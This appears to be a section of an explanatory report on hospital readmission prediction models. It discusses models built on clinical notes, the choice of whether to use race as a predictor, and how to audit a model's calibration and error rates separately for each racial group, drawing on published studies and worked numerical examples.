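The Mayo figures are also of little use for judging accuracy by race. White patients accounted for 90.3% of the discharges and Black patients for 4.0%. The article's counts give readmission rates of 16.4% for white patients and 17.3% for Black patients, but the article reports the model's accuracy only for all patients combined. The Boston data, with 39,455 discharges of Black patients, would have allowed a closer analysis.

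### Models that read clinical notes

All the models so far use structured data, meaning codes, numbers and checkboxes. Much of what doctors and nurses know about a patient is in free text. A note may mention that the patient lives alone on the third floor or didn't seem to follow the instructions about insulin, and there will be no code for either.

Early systems reduced a note to the words or topics it contained. Wang and Zhu point out that topic models, which sort the words of discharge summaries into recurring themes, cannot use the structured data. Language models keep more of the meaning because they take word order and context into account. Developers usually train one in two stages. They first train it to fill in words hidden from a large collection of notes, which requires no information about outcomes. They then train it further on notes labelled with whether the patient was readmitted.

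In *ClinicalBERT* (2019), Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath used the notes of intensive care patients in Boston. Their model predicted 30-day readmission from discharge summaries with an AUC of 0.714, only a little above that of LACE, which uses four numbers. Accuracy improved with scale in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023), in which Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained a model on more than seven million notes from New York University's hospitals. They tested it on live discharges in early 2022, and its AUC was 0.787. That test was more demanding than those used for most models in this field, and the result is close to the Mayo model's without any of its 277 hand-built predictors.

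*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* reports an AUC of 0.75 to 0.76 for predicting readmission with a 2018 deep-learning model from Google that used entire records, including notes. Adisa gives the model's AUC for readmission as above 0.83, but the paper's higher figures are for other outcomes, such as death in hospital.

Timing is a problem again with notes, because doctors sometimes finish the discharge summary after the patient has left. A summary may also include the date of a planned return, such as surgery on the 14th. Developers have to remove late notes and planned returns, or the model will be given information that reveals the outcome it is supposed to predict.

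Neither of the 2026 models used notes. Alkayali and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, along with the lack of good information on family support and on whether patients were ready to go home.

### Why earlier admissions predict so much

In Adisa's model, the number of admissions in the previous 12 months affects predictions far more than any other predictor. Adisa measured this with SHAP, which divides each patient's prediction among the predictors and then averages the size of each predictor's share across patients. Earlier admissions had an average share of 0.085, followed by the number of medications (0.020), the number of diagnoses (0.018) and length of stay (0.014).

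At Mayo the leading predictors were the discharge destination, the burden of other illnesses and earlier use of care. Vital signs, laboratory results and medications added less. The HOSPITAL score gives up to 5 of its 13 points for earlier admissions, so a patient with more than five is already at intermediate risk before staff look at anything else. The counts that Donzé and colleagues published show why:

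| Admissions in the previous year | Potentially avoidable readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 6% |
| 2–5 | 15% |
| More than 5 | 31% |

Earlier admissions predict readmission well because they are nearly the same kind of event, and whatever caused them is probably still present. The cause might be heart failure, trouble paying for medicines, living alone or a local hospital that admits people readily. Unlike a sodium level, which describes a single day, a count of admissions reflects the combined effect of such causes over a year, even when the records don't identify them.

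The count of last year's admissions is useful for finding patients but much less useful for deciding how to help them, because past admissions can't be changed. Donzé and colleagues warn against treating any item in their score as a treatment target. For example, a transfusion that raised a patient's haemoglobin above 12 would improve the score without necessarily lowering the risk of readmission.

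The number of earlier admissions reflects access to hospital as well as illness. Someone who was ill all year but stayed at home because they lacked insurance or transport has no earlier admissions, so a model that relies on this number will predict a lower risk for them than for an equally sick patient who was admitted each time.

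## Deciding whether race should be a predictor

LACE, the HOSPITAL score and Medicare's hospital-wide readmission measure all leave out a patient's recorded race. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* found that 1.9% of the instruments on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, include race or ethnicity. But models built from electronic records may include race unless somebody removes it, because it is already in the data with hundreds of other variables.

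American medicine has been moving away from using race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes how obstetrics and kidney medicine dropped it from their calculators by 2021, and how lung specialists in Europe and the United States endorsed race-free lung function equations in 2023. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a doctor, says the race-free PREVENT equations have been the rule for estimating heart disease risk since March 2026. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes the same shift in a growing number of specialties and institutions. But most of these tools estimate disease or how well an organ works. Readmission also depends on money, transport and local care, so the reasons for removing race from kidney and lung equations aren't enough to decide whether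 a readmission model should use it.

### What each option does to a patient's risk

Developers have four main options:

- **Include race.** Two patients whose records are otherwise identical can get different risks.
- **Leave it out.** Those two patients get the same risk, which is roughly the average for patients like them and so lies closer to the rate of the larger group.
- **Replace it with social-risk variables**, such as income, insurance or neighbourhood deprivation. Risks then differ with patients' circumstances, as far as the hospital has recorded them.
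- **Leave it out of the score but keep it for auditing.** This does not change the predictions, but the hospital can still check whether they are equally accurate for each group.

Whether to include race matters more when race adds a lot of information to the other predictors. In Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues' diabetes study, Black patients had 1.07 times the odds of readmission of white patients after adjustment for roughly the variables a readmission model contains. If a white patient's risk is 15%, a model that includes race would give a Black patient with the same record a risk of 15.9%. If the model leaves race out, and a fifth of the patients are Black, both get about 15.2%. At a threshold of 20%, including race would newly flag only Black patients who would have scored between about 18.9% and 20% if they were white.

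### Why a model without race is not blind to it

A model that leaves out race can still partly reconstruct it from other variables. Suppose that Black patients have a 20% risk of readmission and white patients 15%, wherever they live, and that a model uses patients' neighbourhoods but not their race. In Northside 80% of patients are Black, in Southside 10% are, and the rest are white. The model will predict a risk of 19% for Northside and 15.5% for Southside. These predictions are nearly right for Black patients in Northside and white patients in Southside. But they are four points too high for white patients in Northside and 4.5 points too low for Black patients in Southside, so the largest errors are for people who live mostly among the other group.

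Insurance, language and the choice of hospital can work the same way. So can illnesses that are more common in one group, although a model should include those whether or not they are related to race. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, 35.9% of Black patients had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within three years, compared with 20.7% of white patients. The researchers estimated that removing race from their model would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by only about 3 percentage points. The other predictors accounted for most of the 15-point difference.

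A column in MedCity News (2026) warns that deleting race can make bias harder to see without removing it. This is a good reason to keep race data for auditing, but it doesn't show that race should go back into the score.

### An emergency department model with and without race

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026), Licoppe, An and colleagues at McGill University tested how adding race changes a model's predictions. They used 376,211 emergency department visits in Boston between 2011 and 2019, and trained two neural networks to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Admission is a different outcome from readmission, but the comparison is unusually clean.

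Both networks received the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, urgency rating, and time and manner of arrival, but only one received the patient's race. Training a neural network involves some chance, so the researchers gave both the same starting weights, apart from the extra ones for race, and fed them the same data in the same order. They repeated the process 50 times and averaged the predictions.

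Adding race barely changed overall performance. The AUC went from 0.838 to 0.839, and both networks classified 76.8% of visits correctly. The results by group were very different. In the table, sensitivity is the share of admitted patients the model correctly identified, or 1 minus the FNR.

| Recorded race | Patients admitted | Average change in predicted risk when race is added | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race |
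|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 points | 0.647 | 0.654 |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 points | 0.580 | 0.545 |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 points | 0.584 | 0.552 |
| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 points | 0.535 | 0.432 |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 points | 0.489 | 0.389 |

The test data included 7,113 visits in which the hospital admitted a Black patient. The network that used race missed about 735 more of these admissions than the network that didn't. It also raised about 774 fewer false alarms for Black patients who went home, so its accuracy for Black patients was slightly higher, at 78.8% compared with 78.6%. A developer who looked only at accuracy or AUC would not see this tradeoff.

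The changes follow from each group's recorded outcome rate. The hospital admitted 37.2% of patients overall. Predictions rose for white patients, whose rate was above that average, and fell for every other group, all of which were below it. The researchers then repeated the analysis after duplicating patients from the smaller groups to make all five groups the same size. This lowered the overall rate to about 32%, much closer to the rate for Black patients. The average change for Black patients shrank to −1.5 points, while the change for white patients grew to +3.2. The paper's abstract pairs these balanced figures with effect sizes from the original data, so the table above is a better guide. When the researchers shuffled the race labels at random, the changes almost disappeared, which confirms that they came from race.

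Licoppe and colleagues conclude that race may be more suitable for auditing than for prediction, but their study has some weaknesses as evidence for that. The data contained nothing on housing or education, and the model had no information about earlier admissions or long-term illnesses. Race was therefore probably a proxy for more factors than it would be in a full readmission model. Visits by the same patient could also appear in both the training and test data.

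The study cannot show which network was closer to patients' actual need for a hospital bed, because its records show only whether doctors admitted them. Black patients may have had a lower admission rate because they were younger or less ill on average, in which case the network without race overestimated their need. Or doctors may have sent home Black patients whom they would have admitted if they were white. In that case, the network with race learned to repeat the mistake.

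### A cancer model with and without race

Adding race had nearly the opposite effect in a study of colorectal cancer. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) followed 4,230 patients in Southern California after surgery. They predicted each patient's risk of recurrence within three years, first without race and then with it. The version with race also allowed the effect of race to vary with cancer stage.

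The researchers flagged patients whose risk of recurrence was 5% or more. They set this low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. As a result, they flagged about 70% of the patients who stayed free of cancer.

| Recorded race or ethnicity | Cancer returned | FNR without race | FNR with race | FPR without race | FPR with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
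| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Without race, the model missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among white patients. It was also poorly calibrated for Black patients, with estimates that were too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. Adding race largely corrected this, bringing the calibration slope from 1.51 to 1.09. A slope of 1 means predictions are neither too bunched together nor too spread out. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race could lead to worse care for minority patients.

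Some of these percentages are based on few patients. About 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so the fall in their FNR from 8.3% to 7.0% is a difference of one patient. Across all three minority groups, the model with race missed roughly nine fewer recurrences, but about ten more among white patients. It also flagged around 170 more minority patients whose cancer did not return. As in Boston, adding race left the AUC unchanged (0.75) and mostly moved errors from one group to another.

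Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which adds credit for each recurrence found and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. At a 5% threshold, 19 false alarms cancel out one recurrence found. Adding race raised net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients. For Black patients, it fell from 72.5% to 70.9% of the maximum, because the model found one more recurrence but raised almost 50 more false alarms.

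When the researchers let every predictor have a different effect in each racial group, or built a separate model for each group, the AUC fell to 0.73. Some groups were too small to support so many separate estimates.

In both studies, adding race moved each group's predictions towards that group's recorded outcome rate. Minority patients had lower recorded rates than white patients in Boston and higher ones in California, so adding race raised their FNR in Boston and lowered it in California. The outcomes also differ, because cancer recurrence does not depend on a doctor's choice in the way that admission does, although Khor and colleagues had to infer recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of care, which can be wrong.

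### The likely effect on a readmission model

Readmission lies somewhere between the two. The patient has to become ill again, but also reach a hospital and be judged sick enough to stay. In the national Medicare figures, Black patients are readmitted more often than white patients, so adding race to a model trained on similar data would probably raise Black patients' predicted risks. The model would then flag more of the Black patients who are readmitted, as in the cancer study, but also more of those who aren't.

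The direction is less predictable for other groups. *Social determinants of health predict readmission following COVID-19 hospitalization* covers 91,007 patients. After adjustment, Black patients' odds of 30-day readmission were 1.06 times those of white patients, but Hispanic patients' odds were 0.87 times those of white patients. Including race in a model trained on those data would probably lower Hispanic patients' scores. Yet in Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues' diabetes study, Hispanic patients had a slightly higher readmission rate than white patients before adjustment.

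The weight a model gives to race reflects the combination of patients, hospitals and admission habits in the data used to fit it. If a hospital buys a finished model and the combination is different there, the weight may be the wrong size or even have the wrong sign.

### Using social-risk variables instead

If race helps predict readmission because it stands in for poverty, poor housing or lack of insurance, using those factors directly seems better. They apply to patients of every race, and a hospital can sometimes address them, for example by arranging transport to an appointment. However, the evidence that they improve readmission models is weak.

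The most direct test, *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models*, covers 19,941 admissions to a New York hospital, of which 15.1% led to a potentially avoidable readmission or death within 30 days. The researchers started with a simplified HOSPITAL score, which had an AUC of 0.66. They then added variables about individual patients, such as insurance, language and marital status, and variables about the patient's census tract (an area of about 1,200 to 8,000 people), such as median income, unemployment and crime. Adding either set, or both, raised the AUC to 0.67, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

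The gains were larger in some groups. With both sets, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 for patients on Medicaid, from 0.66 to 0.68 for those aged 65 or over, and from 0.70 to 0.73 for obese patients. These results are less certain than they look because the researchers made 12 comparisons, and the test for obese patients used only about 900 admissions.

The study also can't show whether social variables could replace race, because its individual variables included race and ethnicity. The census tract variables come closer to testing this, although one of them scored minority status and language. They may have added little because the neighbourhoods hardly differed. Patients who returned or died came from tracts with a median income of $104,402, and the others from tracts with $103,763. Insurance separated patients much better, with about 18% of those with both Medicare and Medicaid returning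 or dying, compared with 9% of those with commercial insurance.

Studies of neighbourhood deprivation elsewhere disagree:

- After treatment for *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, patients from the most deprived neighbourhoods had a readmission rate of 26.3%, against 21.3% for other patients, according to *Neighborhood disadvantage and 30-day readmission risk following Clostridioides difficile infection hospitalization*. Adjustment for other differences halved the gap, to 24.1% against 21.6%.
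- For patients with common stomach and bowel conditions, *Neighborhood Socioeconomic Deprivation and 30-Day Outcomes After Admission for Common Gastrointestinal Conditions* reports links with deprivation that mostly vanished after adjustment, though a small one remained for bleeding.
- After heart surgery, patients from the most prosperous areas had the highest readmission rate before adjustment, and *Assessing the impact of socioeconomic distress on hospital readmissions after cardiac surgery* found that neighbourhood distress did not predict readmission independently.

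These studies test whether deprivation is associated with readmission. It can be associated with readmission without improving a model that already includes earlier admissions and other illnesses. Even the strongest result, for *C. difficile*, might add very little to a model's AUC.

Neighbourhood data can also misdescribe a patient, since a well-off person can live in a poor area. The heart-risk researchers kept race partly because an area's average may be wrong for the individual. But the same objection applies to race, which also assigns each person a group's average. Better individual data would help with both problems, but the New York hospital had no record of patients' income, education or occupation. And in the diabetes study, adjusting for household income only slightly reduced the excess odds for Black patients. A hospital that adds social-risk variables shouldn't assume that they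 capture everything race was a proxy for.

### Errors in recorded race

Any use of race depends on it being recorded correctly, and often it isn't. In the New York study, race was recorded as "unknown" for 17.2% of admissions and "other" for another 18.9%, so more than a third had no informative category.

Missing race can itself be a strong predictor. The New York counts imply that 17.9% of patients of unknown race returned or died, compared with 16.4% of Black patients, 14.9% of white patients and about 12% of Asian patients. In the COVID-19 study, however, the odds of readmission for patients with missing race were only 0.15 times those for white patients. A social group is unlikely to have a risk that low, so perhaps these patients' records were incomplete in general, including records of their later admissions. A model that treats "unknown" as another racial group will learn from these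 differences in record-keeping, and its predictions may change if staff start asking patients their race more consistently.

Combining categories loses more information. The Boston data had 33 different entries for race and ethnicity. Licoppe and colleagues reduced them to five groups by taking the first word of each entry, so someone recorded as "Black/Cape Verdean" became Black. They acknowledge that this confuses race with ethnicity and can misclassify people with more than one background. Khor and colleagues had no missing values, but only because their data combined membership and treatment records with preferred language and birth certificates.

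In *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues describe asking patients as the usual gold standard for recording race. They also recommend defining race the same way when building a model and when using it. If the training data come from patients' own answers but a receptionist later guesses, the model's weight for race will be misapplied to patients whose race is guessed wrong.

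Leaving race out of the score avoids that problem, but auditing the score for racial differences still requires accurate race data. If a hospital has recorded some Black patients as white, the audit counts them in the white group, and any accuracy gap will tend to look smaller than it is. Patients with no recorded race drop out of the comparison.

### The case for including race

Ladin and colleagues describe the main argument for including race as "equal treatment for equal risk". If Black patients have a higher risk than white patients with the same record, a model without race will rank Black patients below white patients whose true risk is lower. The extra risk is real even if its causes are unknown and not in the record.

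Their example is diabetes. Among patients with raised blood sugar, Black patients were about 35% more likely than white patients to develop the disease. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of that group if the model left out race and 51% if it included race.

*Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* found a similar problem in screening for lung cancer, where removing race led to substantial underestimates of African Americans' risk. But including race also lowered their estimated life expectancy, which made some of them ineligible because they were predicted to gain fewer years from screening. The researchers propose a compromise called counterfactual eligibility, which keeps race in the model but also admits people who miss the cut-off only because of the lower life expectancy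 attached to their race. No group loses out, because the screening programme can grow to include the extra people. A hospital with enough nurses for 20 patients would have to drop somebody for each person it added.

Supporters also stress that a predictor need not be a cause. Ladin and colleagues agree that race is a social construct and affects health only indirectly, through racism. Race can still improve a prediction by standing in for unmeasured causes.

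### The case against including race

Opponents object that many people will take race to be a biological cause anyway. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue that algorithms that use race as a proxy for biology have led to inappropriate and unjust treatment. They want decision tools to consider social and environmental factors, including racism. The developers of PREVENT left race out because they feared users would read it as a sign of innate difference.

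There is also a moral objection to treating two people differently because of race, even if it improves accuracy. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) calls it wrong to make assumptions about a patient based on race, including assumptions about social circumstances. A weight for race gives every Black patient the same adjustment, including those who have none of the disadvantages it reflects.

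Ladin and colleagues add that using race may damage patients' trust, although they know of no direct evidence of this. The doctor writing in Undark describes the discomfort of using a heart calculator that asked for race, which was hard to find in the record and to discuss in a short appointment.

Some people favour using race only where it reduces disparities. The Digital Medicine Society distinguishes race-based medicine, which treats race as a biological variable, from race-conscious medicine, which focuses on the effects of racism. It gives the example of a heart failure triage tool that uses race to make cardiology admissions more equitable. Setting a different threshold for each racial group would also use race for this purpose.

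### How much the choice matters in practice

Race can improve a model's accuracy without helping patients much. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found that using race improved accuracy substantially but had surprisingly modest clinical benefits, partly because the vast majority of people got the same screening recommendation either way. Those whose recommendation changed were presumably close to the threshold, where screening is only slightly better or worse than not screening.

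*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examined a calculator for urinary infections in young children. In 2022 its developers replaced race with the length of the fever and any earlier infection. The new version detected infections more equally in Black children and other children, and it changed the recommendation about inserting a catheter for 34 of 112 Black children. Yet the expected value of the outcomes, on a scale based on costs, was almost the same as before (0.9499 against 0.9504). The study is too small to rule out a difference between the groups, but it shows that error rates can become more equal without a measurable improvement in health.

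Readmission scores may be an exception, because hospitals use them to ration help. When a doctor and patient discuss a biopsy, the patient needs an accurate estimate, because one that is too high can do as much harm as one that is too low. But a patient about to leave hospital is better off with a high score, which may bring a phone call or a home visit. The threshold for this help depends on how many nurses are available, so a patient just below it may miss help that would have been well worth having. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* that including race may have a larger net benefit when help is rationed.

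Using race as a predictor raises a separate problem in models that compare hospitals. When an algorithm sets rewards, race is likely to stand in for differences in the effort made for each group, according to research summarised on the blog Healthcare Economist. If CMS adjusted for race, it could excuse a hospital for giving Black patients worse care. This objection doesn't apply to a model that ranks patients, because it doesn't reward anyone.

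### Criteria for keeping race

Ladin and colleagues' guidance came from a panel of 14 experts, who agreed on 31 items over five rounds of discussion. For decisions that doctors and patients make together, they concluded that including race in a model may be justified if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter clinically, and not explained by other information the hospital could obtain. For models that ration care, they also wanted a separate judgement about fairness. They recommended using race only where leaving it out would harm people of colour, and telling patients when a model uses it.

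*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) asks developers to specify what role race plays in a model. It might be a proxy for biology, a marker of exposure to some hazard, a signal of structural racism, a means of allocating resources, or a label for checking equity. The paper also asks developers to justify and version their use of race and keep it open to revision. For a readmission model, that could mean recording which racial categories they used and refitting the weight given to race when the data change. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) addresses the leaders who decide which tools a hospital buys, and its materials for them include criteria for retaining race in a model.

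Many hospitals would first have to find out which of their tools use race. A Digital Medicine Society brief, summarised by the California Health Care Foundation, describes a "long tail" of little-known, uncatalogued algorithms in record systems and vendors' software. Hospitals may also have legal duties when their tools use race.

By the panel's criteria, the case for putting race in a readmission model looks fairly weak. Adjusted odds ratios of 1.05 to 1.07 for Black patients change most predictions by a percentage point or less, and better data on illness and circumstances might shrink the effect further. The effect could be larger at a particular hospital, which developers can check by fitting the model with and without race on the same patients. Comparing the overall AUC is not enough, as the Boston study shows, so they also need to compare calibration and FNR for each group and count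 how many patients cross the threshold in each direction.

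## Measuring accuracy separately for each racial group

To audit a readmission model for racial differences, a hospital runs it on past discharges whose outcomes it already knows, and calculates each measure of accuracy for each group:

1. Choose the measures that match the decision the score will inform.
2. Fix the threshold.
3. Calculate each measure for each racial group, with a confidence interval.
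4. Plot predicted against actual readmission rates for each group.
5. Repeat the comparison within each hospital.

Accuracy is easy to calculate for each racial group but harder to interpret, because a model that is equally accurate for two groups can still have very different false positive and false negative rates for them.

### Choosing the measure and the threshold

The PPV is the share of flagged patients who are readmitted. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider it more relevant than the FNR to a doctor, who doesn't yet know which patients will return. But a hospital that uses the scores to decide who gets help also needs to know what share of returning patients it left out. The FNR measures this, so Wang and colleagues worry about it most.

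The false positive rate matters more when a flag can harm the patient. In readmission work, a false positive usually means an unnecessary phone call, which takes up a nurse's time. Calibration matters most when staff read the predicted percentage, or when patients of all groups compete for places on one list.

The threshold should be the one the hospital will use. Van Calster and colleagues derive it by weighing false alarms against missed readmissions. A threshold of 10%, for example, means the hospital will accept up to nine false alarms for each patient it correctly flags. They advise against the Youden index, a common method that picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (1 minus the FPR), because it treats both kinds of error as equally important.

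Wang and colleagues set the threshold for the Medicare measure with the Youden index and used the existing cut-off for LACE. In Maryland, the Medicare measure with its published weights flagged 47% of the patients who were not readmitted and had an FNR of 30%, while LACE flagged 12% and had an FNR of 69%. The two models rank patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, so most of that difference comes from the thresholds. A fair comparison of two models has to set their thresholds so that each flags the same share of patients.

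A hospital that can help only 20 patients a day has no fixed score threshold, because the twentieth-highest score changes daily. Its audit should apply the same rule to past data by ranking each day's discharges by score and flagging the top 20.

### A model that is equally right about two groups

Suppose a model gives every patient a readmission risk of either 30% or 8%, and these risks are exactly right for both racial groups. The groups differ only in how many patients are at each level. The hospital flags every patient at 30%.

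| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (30% risk) | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged and readmitted | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged and not readmitted | 140 | 280 |
| Not flagged (8% risk) | 800 | 600 |
| Not flagged and readmitted | 64 | 48 |
| Not flagged and not readmitted | 736 | 552 |
| **Base rate** | 12.4% | 16.8% |
| **FNR** | 64 ÷ 124 = 51.6% | 48 ÷ 168 = 28.6% |
| **FPR** | 140 ÷ 876 = 16.0% | 280 ÷ 832 = 33.7% |
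| **PPV** | 30% | 30% |
| **AUC** | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The model has a high FNR for group A, missing more than half of the patients who return, while its FPR is twice as high for group B as for group A. Yet none of its risk estimates is wrong. The error rates differ because group B has more high-risk patients, so flagged patients make up a larger share of both its readmitted patients and those who stay well.

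These rates can change even if every existing patient's risk, score and flag stay the same. If the hospital admits another 400 patients from group B whose risk is too low to be flagged, 32 of them will return and 368 won't. The group's FPR falls from 33.7% to 23.3%, and its FNR rises from 28.6% to 40%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes the same argument about courts that use predicted risk to decide which defendants to detain.

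It adds that worse predictions can lower a group's FPR. If the records for group B lost all their useful information, the model could only give every patient in the group the group's average risk of 16.8%. It would then flag nobody in the group, for an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 100%. The estimates would still be calibrated, so good calibration doesn't show that a model can distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

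### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

The best-known dispute over this problem concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company that made it replied that the PPV was the same for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible, because four quantities are tied together in any group. If *p* is the base rate, then

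FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a fraction *p* of *N* patients are readmitted, the model correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag, there are on average (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms, which is 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33, when the PPV is 30%. Dividing the total number of false alarms by the *N* × (1 − *p*) patients who aren't readmitted gives the FPR. For group B, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 0.202 and 1 − FNR is 0.714, so the FPR is 0.202 × 2.33 × 0.714, or 33.7%.

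If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor can differ. With base rates of 12.4% for group A and 16.8% for group B, group B's FPR would have to be 1.43 times group A's. With the national Medicare rates of 22.6% for white patients and 24.8% for Black patients, the FPR for Black patients would have to be 1.13 times the FPR for white patients. The gap can be larger if the FNRs also differ, as they do in the example.

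Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Patients who return have the same average score in both groups.
- Patients who don't return have the same average score in both groups.

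All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. In the example, the average score of patients who return is 18.6% in group A and 23.7% in group B. For those who don't return, it is 11.5% and 15.4%.

The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of patients who return and *y* the average score of those who don't, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. In a calibrated group, the scores average out to the base rate, so

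*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, and therefore *p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*)

The right side is the same for both groups, so the left side must be too, which means the base rates are equal. The only exception is when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, in which case the right side is undefined and the model has predicted every outcome correctly.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can't hold even approximately unless prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Readmission models, with AUCs of about 0.7, are far from perfect. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risks, including a doctor's judgement.

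Equal base rates make equal error rates possible but don't guarantee them. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analysed six ways in which data can differ between groups, including one with equal base rates. In all six cases, a model that knows each person's group and makes the best possible predictions is equally calibrated for the groups, but its error rates are not guaranteed to be equal.

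Using a different threshold for each group can make their error rates more equal but their PPVs less equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with calibrated scores and base rates of 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold of 50%, the first group has an FPR of 26.7% and an FNR of 28.2%, while the second has an FPR of 9.3% and an FNR of 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% nearly equalises both error rates. But by Chouldechova's formula, that group's PPV falls from 68.5% to about 54%, while the first group's stays at 73.1%.

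Researchers disagree about which measure should take priority. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) treats calibration within each group as central and rejects the requirement that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores across groups. Chouldechova shows that unequal error rates can do harm when a high score leads to a penalty, because people who would not have reoffended are punished more often in one group than in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues do not argue for either position.

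Patients with high readmission scores get extra help, so a false negative can leave a patient without help they needed. A hospital needs to check both calibration and the false negative rate for each racial group, because a gap between groups in one doesn't prove a gap in the other.

### Separating a difference in risk from an error

An auditor can check how much of a gap comes from the mix of patients by reweighting one group to match the other. In the example, 40% of patients in group B are at high risk, compared with 20% in group A. Giving high-risk patients in group A a weight of 2 and low-risk patients a weight of 0.75 gives group A the same mix as group B. Group A's FNR becomes 48 ÷ 168, or 28.6%, and the gap disappears.

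If a gap remains after this adjustment, patients with the same score are being readmitted at different rates, so the model is miscalibrated for at least one group. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting adjusted comparisons alongside unadjusted ones. They reweight the whole population to match each group in turn. An auditor can also match on the predictors instead of the score, to test whether patients with similar records are readmitted equally often regardless of race.

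In American census data, when a model predicted whether people had public health insurance, differences in accuracy between racial groups mostly remained after matching people on the predictors. Matching explained more of the differences when the model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000.

Reweighting can't detect every failure. A model that assigns everyone in a group the group's average risk is calibrated, so it passes the test on scores. The method also depends on the recorded outcomes being right. If Black patients are more often readmitted to hospitals the data doesn't cover, a model that underestimates their risk can look well calibrated.

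### Plotting calibration by group

To make a calibration plot, the auditor sorts the patients of one racial group by predicted risk and divides them into five or ten bins of equal size. The plot shows each bin's actual readmission rate against its average prediction. A point on the diagonal means the model was right on average, and a point above it means the model underestimated the risk. The auditor then repeats this for the other groups on the same plot. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed curve with confidence intervals, because a bin can combine patients with very different predictions.

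If the groups' calibration curves differ, the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that decision-makers then have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

The ratio of observed to expected readmissions, a common summary of accuracy, can miss errors within a racial group. Suppose a model gives half of a group's 1,000 patients a risk of 10% and the other half 30%, but the true rates are 5% and 35%. The model predicts 200 readmissions and 200 occur, so the ratio is 1, the ideal value, even though the model underestimates risk for the higher-risk half, who most need help.

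Chouldechova notes that equal calibration doesn't guarantee an equal PPV either. The PPVs match in the worked example only because every flagged patient has the same risk. The hospital could instead flag everyone with a risk of 20% or above. If most flagged patients in one group had a 20% risk and most in the other had a 40% risk, the PPVs would differ even with perfect estimates.

The Brier score is a poor substitute for the plot because it depends on the base rate. In the worked example, the score is 0.101 for group A and 0.128 for group B, which makes the model look worse for group B even though it is perfectly calibrated for both.

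Wang and colleagues compared Brier scores by race and concluded that the models were better calibrated for white patients. But to two decimal places, the Brier scores are identical to the share of patients misclassified, for every model, in both states and for both races. This would happen if they had calculated the scores from yes-or-no flags instead of predicted risks, and the scores would then contain no information about calibration. They also report excellent goodness of fit, citing Hosmer-Lemeshow tests with p-values below 0.001. In that test a small p-value is evidence of a bad fit, although with millions of discharges even a trivial error would produce one. These problems don't affect their false negative and false positive rates, but the study doesn't show which group the models were better calibrated for.

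### What AUC and overall accuracy hide

A group's AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients against others in the same group. A hospital that ranks everyone on one list also compares Black patients with white patients, and the separate AUCs don't measure how well the model does this.

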